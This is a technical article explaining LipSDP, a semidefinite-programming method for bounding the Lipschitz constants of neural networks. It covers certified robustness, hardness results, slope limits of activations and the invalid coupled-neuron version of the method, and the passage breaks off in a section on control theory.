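# LipSDP: semidefinite-programming Lipschitz bounds for neural networks and their restriction to slope-restricted activations

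## Lipschitz constants and the weight-norm product

LipSDP bounds how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes. It takes the weights of a trained network and returns a number $L$ such that any two inputs a distance $d$ apart have outputs at most $L \cdot d$ apart. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. SDP stands for semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. The method applies to activation functions whose slopes stay between two fixed limits, which includes common ones such as ReLU and tanh but excludes newer activations that sort or reflect groups of coordinates.

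A feed-forward network with $l$ weight matrices starts from an input $x^0 = x$ and computes its hidden layers one after another:

$$x^i = \varphi(W_i x^{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, l-1.$$

The output is $f(x) = W_l x^{l-1} + b_l$. The $W_i$ are weight matrices, the $b_i$ are bias vectors, and $\varphi$ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately, for instance $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The entries of $W_i x^{i-1} + b_i$ are the pre-activations of layer $i$.

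The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_2 \le L \, \lVert x - y \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Both changes are measured in the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm unless the text names another. A Lipschitz bound is any number proven to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant, but a bound far above the constant is of little use.

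### What a bound certifies

The main application is robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The gap between the top two scores is the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

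$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

can change the decision. The $\sqrt{2}$ has a simple origin. The difference between the scores of classes $t$ and $j$ is the inner product of the output vector with a vector that has $+1$ in position $t$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the length of that vector is $\sqrt{2}$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the output by at most $L \lVert \delta \rVert_2$, so it can close the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\, L \lVert \delta \rVert_2$.

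For a margin of 2, the certified radius is $2/(10\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.141$ with $L = 10$ and about 0.071 with $L = 20$. If 10 and 20 are two bounds for the same network, the weaker bound halves the certified radius but does not change the network's robustness.

Tsuzuku and colleagues broke down the gap between their Lipschitz bound and the smallest successful attack for a convolutional network trained in the usual way. Their layer-by-layer upper bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Using the largest gradient near each data point instead of the largest overall narrowed the gap by only a further factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 to the smallest successful attack. The factor of 40 may overstate how loose the bound was, since the true Lipschitz constant may exceed the largest gradient found, but the bound still accounted for most of the gap.

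Fazlyab and colleagues mention two other uses of Lipschitz bounds. In control engineering, the Lipschitz constant of a neural-network controller limits its gain, which helps to prove that a feedback loop is stable. In learning theory, the constant appears in bounds on generalization error.

### The slope matrix and the Jacobian

Biases drop out when one output is subtracted from another, and the weights act linearly, so the difficulty comes from the activations. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs $x$ and $y$, with pre-activations $z$ and $z'$. For each neuron $j$, draw the chord of the activation function between $z_j$ and $z'_j$. Its slope is

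$$d_j = \frac{\varphi(z_j) - \varphi(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j},$$

which for ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. (If the two pre-activations coincide, any value between 0 and 1 will do.) Placing these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the slope matrix, gives $\varphi(z) - \varphi(z') = D(z - z')$, and therefore

$$f(x) - f(y) = W_2 D W_1 (x - y).$$

This identity is exact. As $y$ approaches $x$, the chord slopes become derivatives and $W_2 D W_1$ becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For deeper networks, the chain rule gives the same pattern, $W_l D_{l-1} W_{l-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$.

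The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs where the Jacobian exists. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. In a ReLU network, each diagonal entry of the Jacobian's slope matrices is 0 (neuron off) or 1 (neuron on), so finding the constant means finding which pattern of on and off neurons gives the largest norm, among the patterns that some input produces. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ patterns.

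### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked on every such network would therefore imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In their proof, $W_2$ is a row of ones. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the columns of $W_1$, and let $d$ be the vector of slopes on the diagonal of $D$. Then $W_2 D W_1$ is the row $(h_1^\top d, \dots, h_n^\top d)$, whose squared length is $\sum_i (h_i^\top d)^2$. If the $h_i$ are linearly independent, each on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant is the maximum of this sum over all $d$ with entries between 0 and 1. Maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube is a classic NP-hard problem.

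*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a 2025 paper, proves that for ReLU networks with two hidden layers it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time upper bound, including LipSDP's, can be guaranteed to stay within a fixed factor (such as 100) of the true constant on all deep networks, so good performance depends on the particular networks being analyzed.

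The problem also remains hard when the network has few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that for deep ReLU networks with a single scalar input, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. Restricting the weights makes the problem easier only in some norms. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the $\ell_1$ constant of a ReLU network that is convex in its input can be computed in polynomial time. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that the problem stays hard for the Euclidean norm with one hidden layer, even when every output weight equals 1.

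### Why sampling gives only a lower bound

The Jacobian is easy to compute at a single input, so one can estimate the Lipschitz constant by computing the Jacobian's norm at many inputs and keeping the largest. This gives a sampled lower bound, because the true constant is the maximum over all inputs. The steepest region may well lie between the samples, and a radius computed from the sampled value would then be too large.

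Scaman and Virmaux measured how much sampling can miss by training ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid can cover the space and come very close to the true constant. On their ten-layer network, the grid search found a Jacobian norm of 17.1. The largest norm at the data points was 10.04, and simulated annealing, a randomized search, reached only 5.77. A robustness radius certified from that last figure would have been about three times too large. Gradient ascent does not help with ReLU networks because the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so the gradient of its norm is zero there. A grid is infeasible in high dimensions, which leaves only the weaker searches. Sampled values are still useful as lower bounds, since the true constant lies between the sampled value and the best proven upper bound.

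### The weight-norm product

The simplest upper bound follows from the chain rule. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and a slope matrix with entries between 0 and 1 never lengthens a vector. Applying both facts to $W_l D_{l-1} W_{l-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$ gives

$$L \le \lVert W_l \rVert_2 \, \lVert W_{l-1} \rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_1 \rVert_2 .$$

This is the weight-norm product. Each factor is cheap to estimate by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose over and over until it lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. (The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict certificate also has to account for the remaining error.)

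The weight-norm product quickly becomes looser as networks get deeper. The table shows Scaman and Virmaux's results for their two-dimensional problem, with 20 neurons in each layer. SeqLip is their refinement of the product, and the last column gives the ratio of the product to the grid-search value.

| Layers | Weight-norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | Product / grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
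| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The product of weight norms grows ninefold between four and seven layers, although the networks themselves hardly get steeper. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is $3.62 \times 10^7$. With a margin of 2, that certifies a radius of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, far less than one step of brightness in a digital image.

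The weight-norm product is exact only if each slope matrix maps the direction in which one weight matrix's output is largest onto the direction that the next weight matrix stretches most. These directions usually differ, and a diagonal slope matrix can do little to align them. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that for two random directions in a high-dimensional space, the best slope matrix achieves an overlap of only $1/\pi$. If every weight matrix had one dominant direction, independent of the others, the product would be too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight matrices. This case is idealized, since trained weight matrices are not independent and often have several strong directions.

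A network with two neurons is enough to show the effect. Consider

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

This function is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. As a network it has

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

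Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the weight-norm product is 2, twice the true value.

The slope matrix explains the difference. With $D = \mathrm{diag}(d_1, d_2)$, the Jacobian is $W_2 D W_1 = d_1 - d_2$. When both neurons are on, their contributions cancel and the slope is 0. The Jacobian's absolute value is at most 1, reached when one neuron is on and the other is off. The contributions would have to add to reach 2, but the minus sign in $W_2$ prevents this for all slopes between 0 and 1. The product depends only on the norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$, which would be the same if the minus sign were a plus.

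The formula also holds when the two inputs are on different pieces of the function. For $x = 2$ and $y = 0.5$, the pre-activations are $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the activations are $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. The chord slopes are 1 and 2/3, so $W_2 D W_1 = 1/3$. Multiplying by the input difference of 1.5 gives 0.5, which equals $g(2) - g(0.5)$.

The pattern bound is the largest norm of $W_2 D W_1$ over all slope matrices $D$, including any that never occur. For $g$, both the pattern bound and LipSDP give 1.

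### Other ways to get a tighter bound

Researchers have tried several methods between the easily computed weight-norm product and the intractable exact constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review most of them and find a trade-off between tightness, speed and the size of network a method can handle. Mixed-integer search, as in LipMIP, encodes the on/off state of each ReLU as a discrete choice. It finds the exact $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ constant over a limited region of inputs, but requires a lot of computation. Bound propagation, as in Fast-Lip, works out which neurons must be on or off for all inputs near a given point and uses this to bound the gradient. The bound is approximate and holds only near that point. CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients with extreme-value statistics, which scales well but does not guarantee a bound.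 Polynomial optimization writes the ReLU and its derivative as polynomial constraints and solves a series of increasingly tight relaxations. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, used it on a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons and got an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 2.68, against 4.68 from an earlier linear-programming method and a sampled lower bound of 1.86. A tighter version of the linear-programming method ran out of memory on the same network. Combettes and Pesquet treat activations as averaged operators, a class of maps that never increase distances. Fazlyab and colleagues note that this approach handles wide layers well but that the computation it requires grows exponentially with depth. They also warn that the fast, greedy version of SeqLip may return a number below the true constant, so its result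 is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP belongs to the convex relaxations, and following it requires a few facts about matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This is the same as having no negative eigenvalue. For a 2×2 matrix the test is simple:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a \ge 0, \; c \ge 0 \; \text{ and } \; ac \ge b^2 .$$

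A matrix $M$ is negative semidefinite, written $M \preceq 0$, if $-M$ is positive semidefinite. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix to be semidefinite, where each entry is a linear function of some unknowns plus a constant. A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to such an inequality.

Here is a small one. Choose $\rho$ and $t$ so that $\rho$ is as small as possible while

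$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho & t \\ t & 2t - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

By the 2×2 test, $t$ must exceed 1/2 and $\rho$ must be at least $t^2/(2t-1)$. Taking $t = 2$ allows $\rho = 4/3$, and $t = 1$ allows $\rho = 1$. No choice of $t$ allows $\rho$ below 1, because $t^2 - (2t - 1) = (t-1)^2$ is never negative. For example, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $t = 1$, the vector $v = (1, -1)$ gives $v^\top M v = -0.1$, so the condition fails. The entries of the matrix are linear in $\rho$ and $t$, but the resulting limit on $\rho$ is curved, which is why semidefinite programs can express conditions that linear programs cannot.

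Semidefinite programs are tractable because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The permitted values of the unknowns therefore form a convex set, and a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

Semidefinite programs can bound Lipschitz constants because squared lengths are quadratic. For a purely linear map $x \mapsto Wx$, the inequality $\lVert Wx \rVert_2^2 \le \rho \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ holds for all $x$ exactly when $\rho I - W^\top W \succeq 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The smallest such $\rho$ is the square of the Lipschitz constant $L$, so a semidefinite program that minimizes $\rho = L^2$ finds the constant exactly. For a network with activations, $W$ becomes $W_2 D W_1$, where the slope matrix $D$ changes with the pair of inputs, so a single matrix inequality has to cover every slope matrix.

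## Turning slope limits on activations into quadratic constraints

LipSDP handles the changing slope matrix by replacing each activation function with an inequality that relates the change in a neuron's pre-activation to the change in its output. The inequality follows from the slope limits alone, and a semidefinite program can use it because it is quadratic.

### From a chord to an inequality

A function $\varphi$ of one variable is slope-restricted on $[\alpha, \beta]$ if every chord of its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

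$$\alpha \le \frac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')}{z - z'} \le \beta \quad \text{for all } z \ne z'.$$

Take one neuron at two inputs, with pre-activations $z$ and $z'$. Let $\Delta z = z - z'$ be the change in the pre-activation, $\Delta v = \varphi(z) - \varphi(z')$ the change in the activation, and $s = \Delta v / \Delta z$ the slope of the chord. A number $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly when $(s - \alpha)(s - \beta) \le 0$. Multiplying by $\Delta z^2$, which is never negative, removes the fraction:

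$$(\Delta v - \alpha \Delta z)(\Delta v - \beta \Delta z) \le 0.$$

Expanding the product and multiplying by $-2$ gives the form that Fazlyab and colleagues use:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha + \beta \\ \alpha + \beta & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

With the limits 0 and 1, which fit ReLU and tanh, this simplifies to

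$$\Delta v \, (\Delta z - \Delta v) \ge 0 .$$

If a ReLU neuron is on at both inputs, such as $z' = 1$ and $z = 3$, then $\Delta v = \Delta z$ and the left side is 0. If the neuron is off at both inputs, then $\Delta v = 0$ and the left side is also 0. The left side is positive only if the neuron switches between off and on. For $z' = -1$ and $z = 2$, $\Delta z = 3$ and $\Delta v = 2$, so the left side is $2 \cdot (3 - 2) = 2$. The absolute value function violates the inequality because its slope is $-1$ for negative inputs. For $z' = -2$ and $z = -1$, it has $\Delta z = 1$ and $\Delta v = -1$, so the left side is $-1 \cdot (1 + 1) = -2$.

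For a single neuron, the inequality captures the slope limits completely, because it holds exactly when $\Delta v = d \, \Delta z$ for some $d$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It does not account for the neuron's position on the activation curve. For example, a ReLU neuron has slope 1 whenever both pre-activations are positive, but the inequality still allows any slope from 0 to 1. The biases, which determine each neuron's position, therefore do not affect the result.

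Much of the bound's tightness comes from the lower slope limit. ReLU never increases distances, which alone gives only the weaker inequality $\Delta v^2 \le \Delta z^2$ and allows slopes from $-1$ to 1. For the earlier example $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, whose Jacobian is $d_1 - d_2$, the weaker inequality would give a bound of 2, no better than the weight-norm product.

The inequality is an incremental quadratic constraint, which is a quadratic inequality that the changes in input and output satisfy for every pair of inputs. A Lipschitz bound needs this kind of constraint. A simpler one, $\varphi(z)(z - \varphi(z)) \ge 0$, compares each activation only with $\varphi(0) = 0$. It keeps the graph between the horizontal axis and the line $v = z$, but a function in that region can still be very steep. For example, let $\varphi$ be 0 up to $z = 1$, rise with slope 10 until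 it meets the line at $z = 10/9$, and follow the line from there. This function satisfies the simpler constraint, but its Lipschitz constant is 10.

### Adding up the neurons

A layer has one such inequality per neuron. LipSDP multiplies each by a nonnegative weight $\lambda_i$ and adds them up. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the multiplier, the sum for a whole layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta T & (\alpha + \beta) T \\ (\alpha + \beta) T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 ,$$

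where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta v$ are now vectors. For the limits 0 and 1 this means $\sum_i \lambda_i \, \Delta v_i (\Delta z_i - \Delta v_i) \ge 0$.

The summed inequality is weaker than the separate ones, because a surplus at one neuron can offset a violation at another. Take two neurons with $\Delta z = (2, 1)$ and the impossible response $\Delta v = (1, -0.5)$, in which the second neuron has slope $-0.5$. With equal weights, the sum is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, so the combined inequality allows this response. Changing the weights to 1 and 2 makes the sum $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which rules the response out.

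For a fixed $\Delta z$, the separate inequalities confine $\Delta v$ to a box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at $\Delta z$. With equal weights, the combined inequality confines $\Delta v$ only to the ball whose diameter is the segment from the origin to $\Delta z$. Unequal positive weights turn the ball into an ellipsoid that still passes through every corner of the box. The program searches over these ellipsoids for the one that gives the best bound for the network's weight matrices.

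Fazlyab and colleagues offer two versions of this choice. LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate weight for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight per layer, which makes the program smaller but restricts it to balls, so its bound is never tighter than LipSDP-Neuron's.

Two neurons are enough to show how such a sum produces a Lipschitz bound. Suppose both neurons of $g$ receive the same change $\delta$ and respond with changes $p$ and $q$, so that the output changes by $p - q$. Adding the two inequalities with weight 1 gives $p^2 + q^2 \le \delta (p + q)$. Therefore

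$$(p - q)^2 = 2(p^2 + q^2) - (p + q)^2 \le 2\delta(p+q) - (p+q)^2 = \delta^2 - (\delta - p - q)^2 \le \delta^2 .$$

The output never changes by more than the input does, so $L = 1$ is a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP automates this kind of proof for larger networks.

### Origins in control theory and convex analysis

Control engineers used this technique long before anyone applied it to neural networks. One of their standard problems is the Lurye system, a feedback loop between a linear system and a nonlinear component such as an actuator that saturates. Engineers may know the nonlinear curve only roughly, so they replace it with an inequality and prove stability for every curve that satisfies the inequality. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) note in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* that robust control also uses quadratic constraints for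 unmodeled dynamics and uncertain parameters. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) point out in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that neural networks suit this technique because they too consist of linear maps joined by simple nonlinear functions.

Fazlyab and colleagues present the inequality in terms of convex functions. If the slopes of $\varphi$ are never negative, its antiderivative is convex. For ReLU the antiderivative is $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, z)^2$, and for tanh it is $\log \cosh z$. The slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also limit the curvature of this convex function. The convex formulation also covers softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities. Each output of softmax depends on every input, so there is no separate slope for each coordinate. But softmax is the gradient of a smooth convex function, and it satisfies the quadratic inequality with $\alpha = 0$ and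 $\beta = 1$, provided that $T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Revay and colleagues prove a related equivalence. A scalar function has slopes between 0 and 1 exactly when it has the form

$$\varphi(z) = \arg\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}(u - z)^2 + h(u)$$

for some convex function $h$. For ReLU, $h$ is zero for $u \ge 0$ and infinite for $u < 0$, so the minimizer is the nonnegative number closest to $z$. They use this to study equilibrium networks, in which the hidden layer is the solution of an equation that contains the hidden layer itself. The equivalence turns the equation into a convex optimization problem, and this proves that a solution exists.

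### Slope limits of common activations

The derivation above assumes only that the activation is a scalar function applied to each coordinate separately and that its chord slopes are bounded. Papers on LipSDP often assume more. Fazlyab and colleagues require $\alpha \ge 0$, and Revay and colleagues require slopes between 0 and 1.

The first property excludes MaxMin, which takes a pair of numbers and returns the larger one followed by the smaller one. When its input changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, its output changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. The first output coordinate changes although the first input coordinate does not, so $\Delta v_1 (\Delta z_1 - \Delta v_1) = 1 \cdot (0 - 1) = -1$. No finite slope limits allow this, because they all require $\Delta v_1 = 0$ when $\Delta z_1 = 0$.

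For differentiable functions, the slope limits are the smallest and largest values of the derivative, because the slope of a chord is the average of the derivative between its endpoints. If the derivative approaches an extreme value without reaching it, that value is still the limit. The table gives the limits for six common activations. In the formula for GELU, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

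| Activation | Formula | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | $\max(az, z)$ with $0 < a < 1$ | $a$ | 1 |
| tanh | $\tanh z$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| GELU | $z \, \Phi(z)$ | −0.129 | 1.129 |
| SiLU | $z/(1 + e^{-z})$ | −0.100 | 1.100 |

Slope limits that are too wide still give a valid Lipschitz bound, but a looser one. Fazlyab and colleagues list limits of 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, while *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact upper limit of 1/4. Using 1 instead of 1/4 multiplies the LipSDP bound by 4 for each hidden layer, so the bound for a sigmoid network with three hidden layers is 64 times larger.

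The values for GELU and SiLU come from setting the second derivative to zero. GELU has its lowest slope at $z = -\sqrt{2}$ and its highest at $z = \sqrt{2}$. SiLU has its lowest at about $-2.4$ and its highest at about $2.4$. The table rounds these limits outward so they remain valid. Both functions decrease for some negative inputs, which makes $\alpha$ negative. They are therefore exceptions to the statement by Fazlyab and colleagues that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy the slope condition with $\alpha \ge 0$.

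### Activations with negative slopes

The quadratic inequality also holds for negative $\alpha$, because $(s - \alpha)(s - \beta) \le 0$ exactly when $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whatever their signs, and multiplying by the nonnegative factor $\Delta z^2$ preserves the inequality. Hashemi and colleagues state it for differentiable activations with no condition on the sign of $\alpha$. They also allow each neuron to have its own slope limits, which helps when the inputs stay within a limited region. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) likewise uses slopes in a general interval $[k_1, k_2]$ and treats $[-1, 1]$ separately.

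LipSDP also remains valid when $\alpha$ is negative, because its proof combines the summed inequality with the Lipschitz condition and does not depend on the sign of $\alpha$. The only change is that the term $-2\alpha\beta T$, which is zero for ReLU, becomes positive and raises the bound.

Using the slope limits 0 and 1 for GELU or SiLU can give a bound that is too small. For the one-neuron network $f(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x)$, the program would return 1, although the true Lipschitz constant is about 1.129. The weight-norm product also relies on activations never increasing distances, so for GELU it needs an extra factor of 1.129 for each hidden layer, or about 3.4 in total for ten hidden layers.

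The wider limits can also make the bound much looser. The bound was exact for $g$, which uses ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU gives the function $\mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(x - 1)$, whose Jacobian is again $d_1 - d_2$. The slope limits allow this difference to reach $1.129 + 0.129 = 1.258$, and LipSDP returns this value. The function's true Lipschitz constant is about 0.735, because the two neurons' inputs always differ by 1 and GELU's slope cannot change by 1.258 over that distance.

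Some results that build on the inequality require $\alpha \ge 0$. GELU and SiLU decrease for some inputs, so they are not gradients of convex functions. The convex interpretation and the existence proof of Revay and colleagues therefore do not apply to them.

To train networks with a small Lipschitz bound, Pauli and colleagues hold $T$ fixed and treat the weights as unknowns. Their constraint is not convex in the weights when $\alpha > 0$, so they set $\alpha = 0$. This is safe for leaky ReLU, because lowering a positive $\alpha$ to 0 widens the slope interval. If $\alpha$ is negative, however, raising it to 0 narrows the interval and would make the certificate invalid. The method therefore rules out non-monotonic activations, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*.

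Their remedy is a loop transformation, a standard technique in control theory. It splits the activation into a linear part and a remainder:

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2} \, z + \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2} \, \psi(z) .$$

The remainder $\psi$ always has slopes between $-1$ and 1. For GELU, the split is $0.5 z + 0.629\,\psi(z)$. Substituting the split into the quadratic inequality gives $\Delta\psi^2 \le \Delta z^2$, where $\Delta\psi$ is the change in $\psi$, so the transformation loses no information about the slopes. Even without this transformation, the constraint is convex in the weights when $\alpha$ is negative and $T$ is fixed, because the term that makes it non-convex for positive $\alpha$ changes sign.

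### Why constraints cannot couple different neurons

The 2019 paper contained a third version of the program, LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues described as the most accurate. It allowed $T$ to have entries off the diagonal. The idea was that all neurons use the same activation function, so two different neurons $i$ and $j$ at the same input are two points on one curve. The chord between these points also has a slope between 0 and 1, and therefore

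$$(v_i - v_j)\big((z_i - z_j) - (v_i - v_j)\big) \ge 0 ,$$

where $v_i = \varphi(z_i)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. This inequality is correct. With $e_i$ denoting the vector that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, it corresponds to the multiplier $T = (e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has about $n^2/2$ such pairs, and LipSDP-Network could give a weight to each.

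But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, so it needs the inequality for changes:

$$(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)\big((\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) - (\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper incorrectly states that this also holds. The quantity $\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j$ involves four points on the curve, two for each neuron, and the slope limits do not relate one neuron's chord to the other's.

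In their proof, Fazlyab and colleagues fix one input and define, for each neuron, a shifted function $\delta \mapsto \varphi(z_i + \delta) - \varphi(z_i)$, which gives the neuron's response to a change $\delta$. Each shifted function passes through the origin and has slopes between 0 and 1. They then mistakenly apply the inequality for two neurons with the same function. As Revay and colleagues explain, the shifted functions generally differ, because each depends on its neuron's own starting point $z_i$.

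Pauli and colleagues disproved the lemma with a pair of ReLU neurons. Let the pre-activations be $(0, 1)$ at one input and $(-1.5, 0)$ at the other. The changes are then $\Delta z = (1.5, 1)$ and $\Delta v = (0, 1)$. With $T = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top$, the quadratic form is

$$2(\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2)(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2) - 2(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 = 2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot (-1) - 2 = -3 ,$$

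although by the lemma it should be at least 0. (Pauli and colleagues print $-2$, which is the value for a second pair of $(-1, 0)$. The lemma fails either way.)

### A false certificate

Their other counterexample is a complete network for which LipSDP-Network gives a badly wrong answer. It has one input, one output and two tanh neurons:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = -0.5 .$$

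This network computes $f(x) = \tanh(x + 1) - \tanh(x - 1) - 0.5$. It differs from $\cos(x)$ by at most 0.0843 between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so Pauli and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as about 1. The largest absolute value of the derivative is about 0.93, near $x = \pm 1.06$.

Both neurons have the input weight $-1$, so any change in the input changes their pre-activations equally, and $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 = 0$. The coupled inequality then becomes

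$$-(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

which forces $\Delta v_1 = \Delta v_2$. The output changes by $\Delta v_2 - \Delta v_1$, so according to the inequality it never changes at all. LipSDP-Network would accept any positive $L$, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for a function that looks like a cosine.

The two neurons respond differently to the same change because they start from different points on the tanh curve. As $x$ goes from $-1$ to 0, the first pre-activation goes from 0 to $-1$, where tanh is steep, and the first activation falls by 0.762. The second pre-activation goes from 2 to 1, where tanh is much flatter, and the second activation falls by only 0.202. The output rises by 0.559.

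With a diagonal $T$, the program gives a valid bound for this network. The Jacobian is $d_1 - d_2$, as for $g$, so the earlier calculation with weights of 1 proves the bound $L = 1$, which is about 7% above the true constant.

### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

These examples are not isolated cases. No multiplier with an entry off the diagonal works for all pairs of inputs. To see this, write the changes in the activations as $\Delta v = D \Delta z$, where $D$ is the slope matrix. For slopes between 0 and 1, the summed inequality becomes

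$$\Delta z^\top (DT + TD - 2DTD) \, \Delta z \ge 0 .$$

If $\Delta z$ can point in any direction, the matrix in brackets must be positive semidefinite for every $D$ that can occur. Take two neurons, the first on and the second off, so that $D = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{gives} \quad DT + TD - 2DTD = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b \\ b & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

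The eigenvalues of this matrix are $b$ and $-b$. One of them is negative unless $b = 0$, so the off-diagonal entry must be zero.

The proof extends to any number of neurons, since we can leave all but two of the pre-activations unchanged. It also extends to other slope limits. If the first neuron has slope $\beta$ and the second has slope $\alpha$, the corresponding matrix has zeros on the diagonal and $(\beta - \alpha)^2 b$ off the diagonal. The slope of a tanh neuron gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, which is enough to force $b = 0$. The proof covers only constraints of this form, where the same $T$ appears in every block. Other quadratic inequalities may still involve several neurons at once.

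### The same problem in control theory

Control theorists had come across this problem years earlier. They call a nonlinear component positive if the inner product of its input and output is never negative. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (Chaffey, 2021) defines a stronger property, incremental positivity: for any two inputs, the inner product of the difference between the inputs and the difference between the outputs is never negative. A multiplier is a linear operator that engineers introduce into the analysis of a feedback loop to prove stability in more cases. A multiplier with memory is called dynamic.

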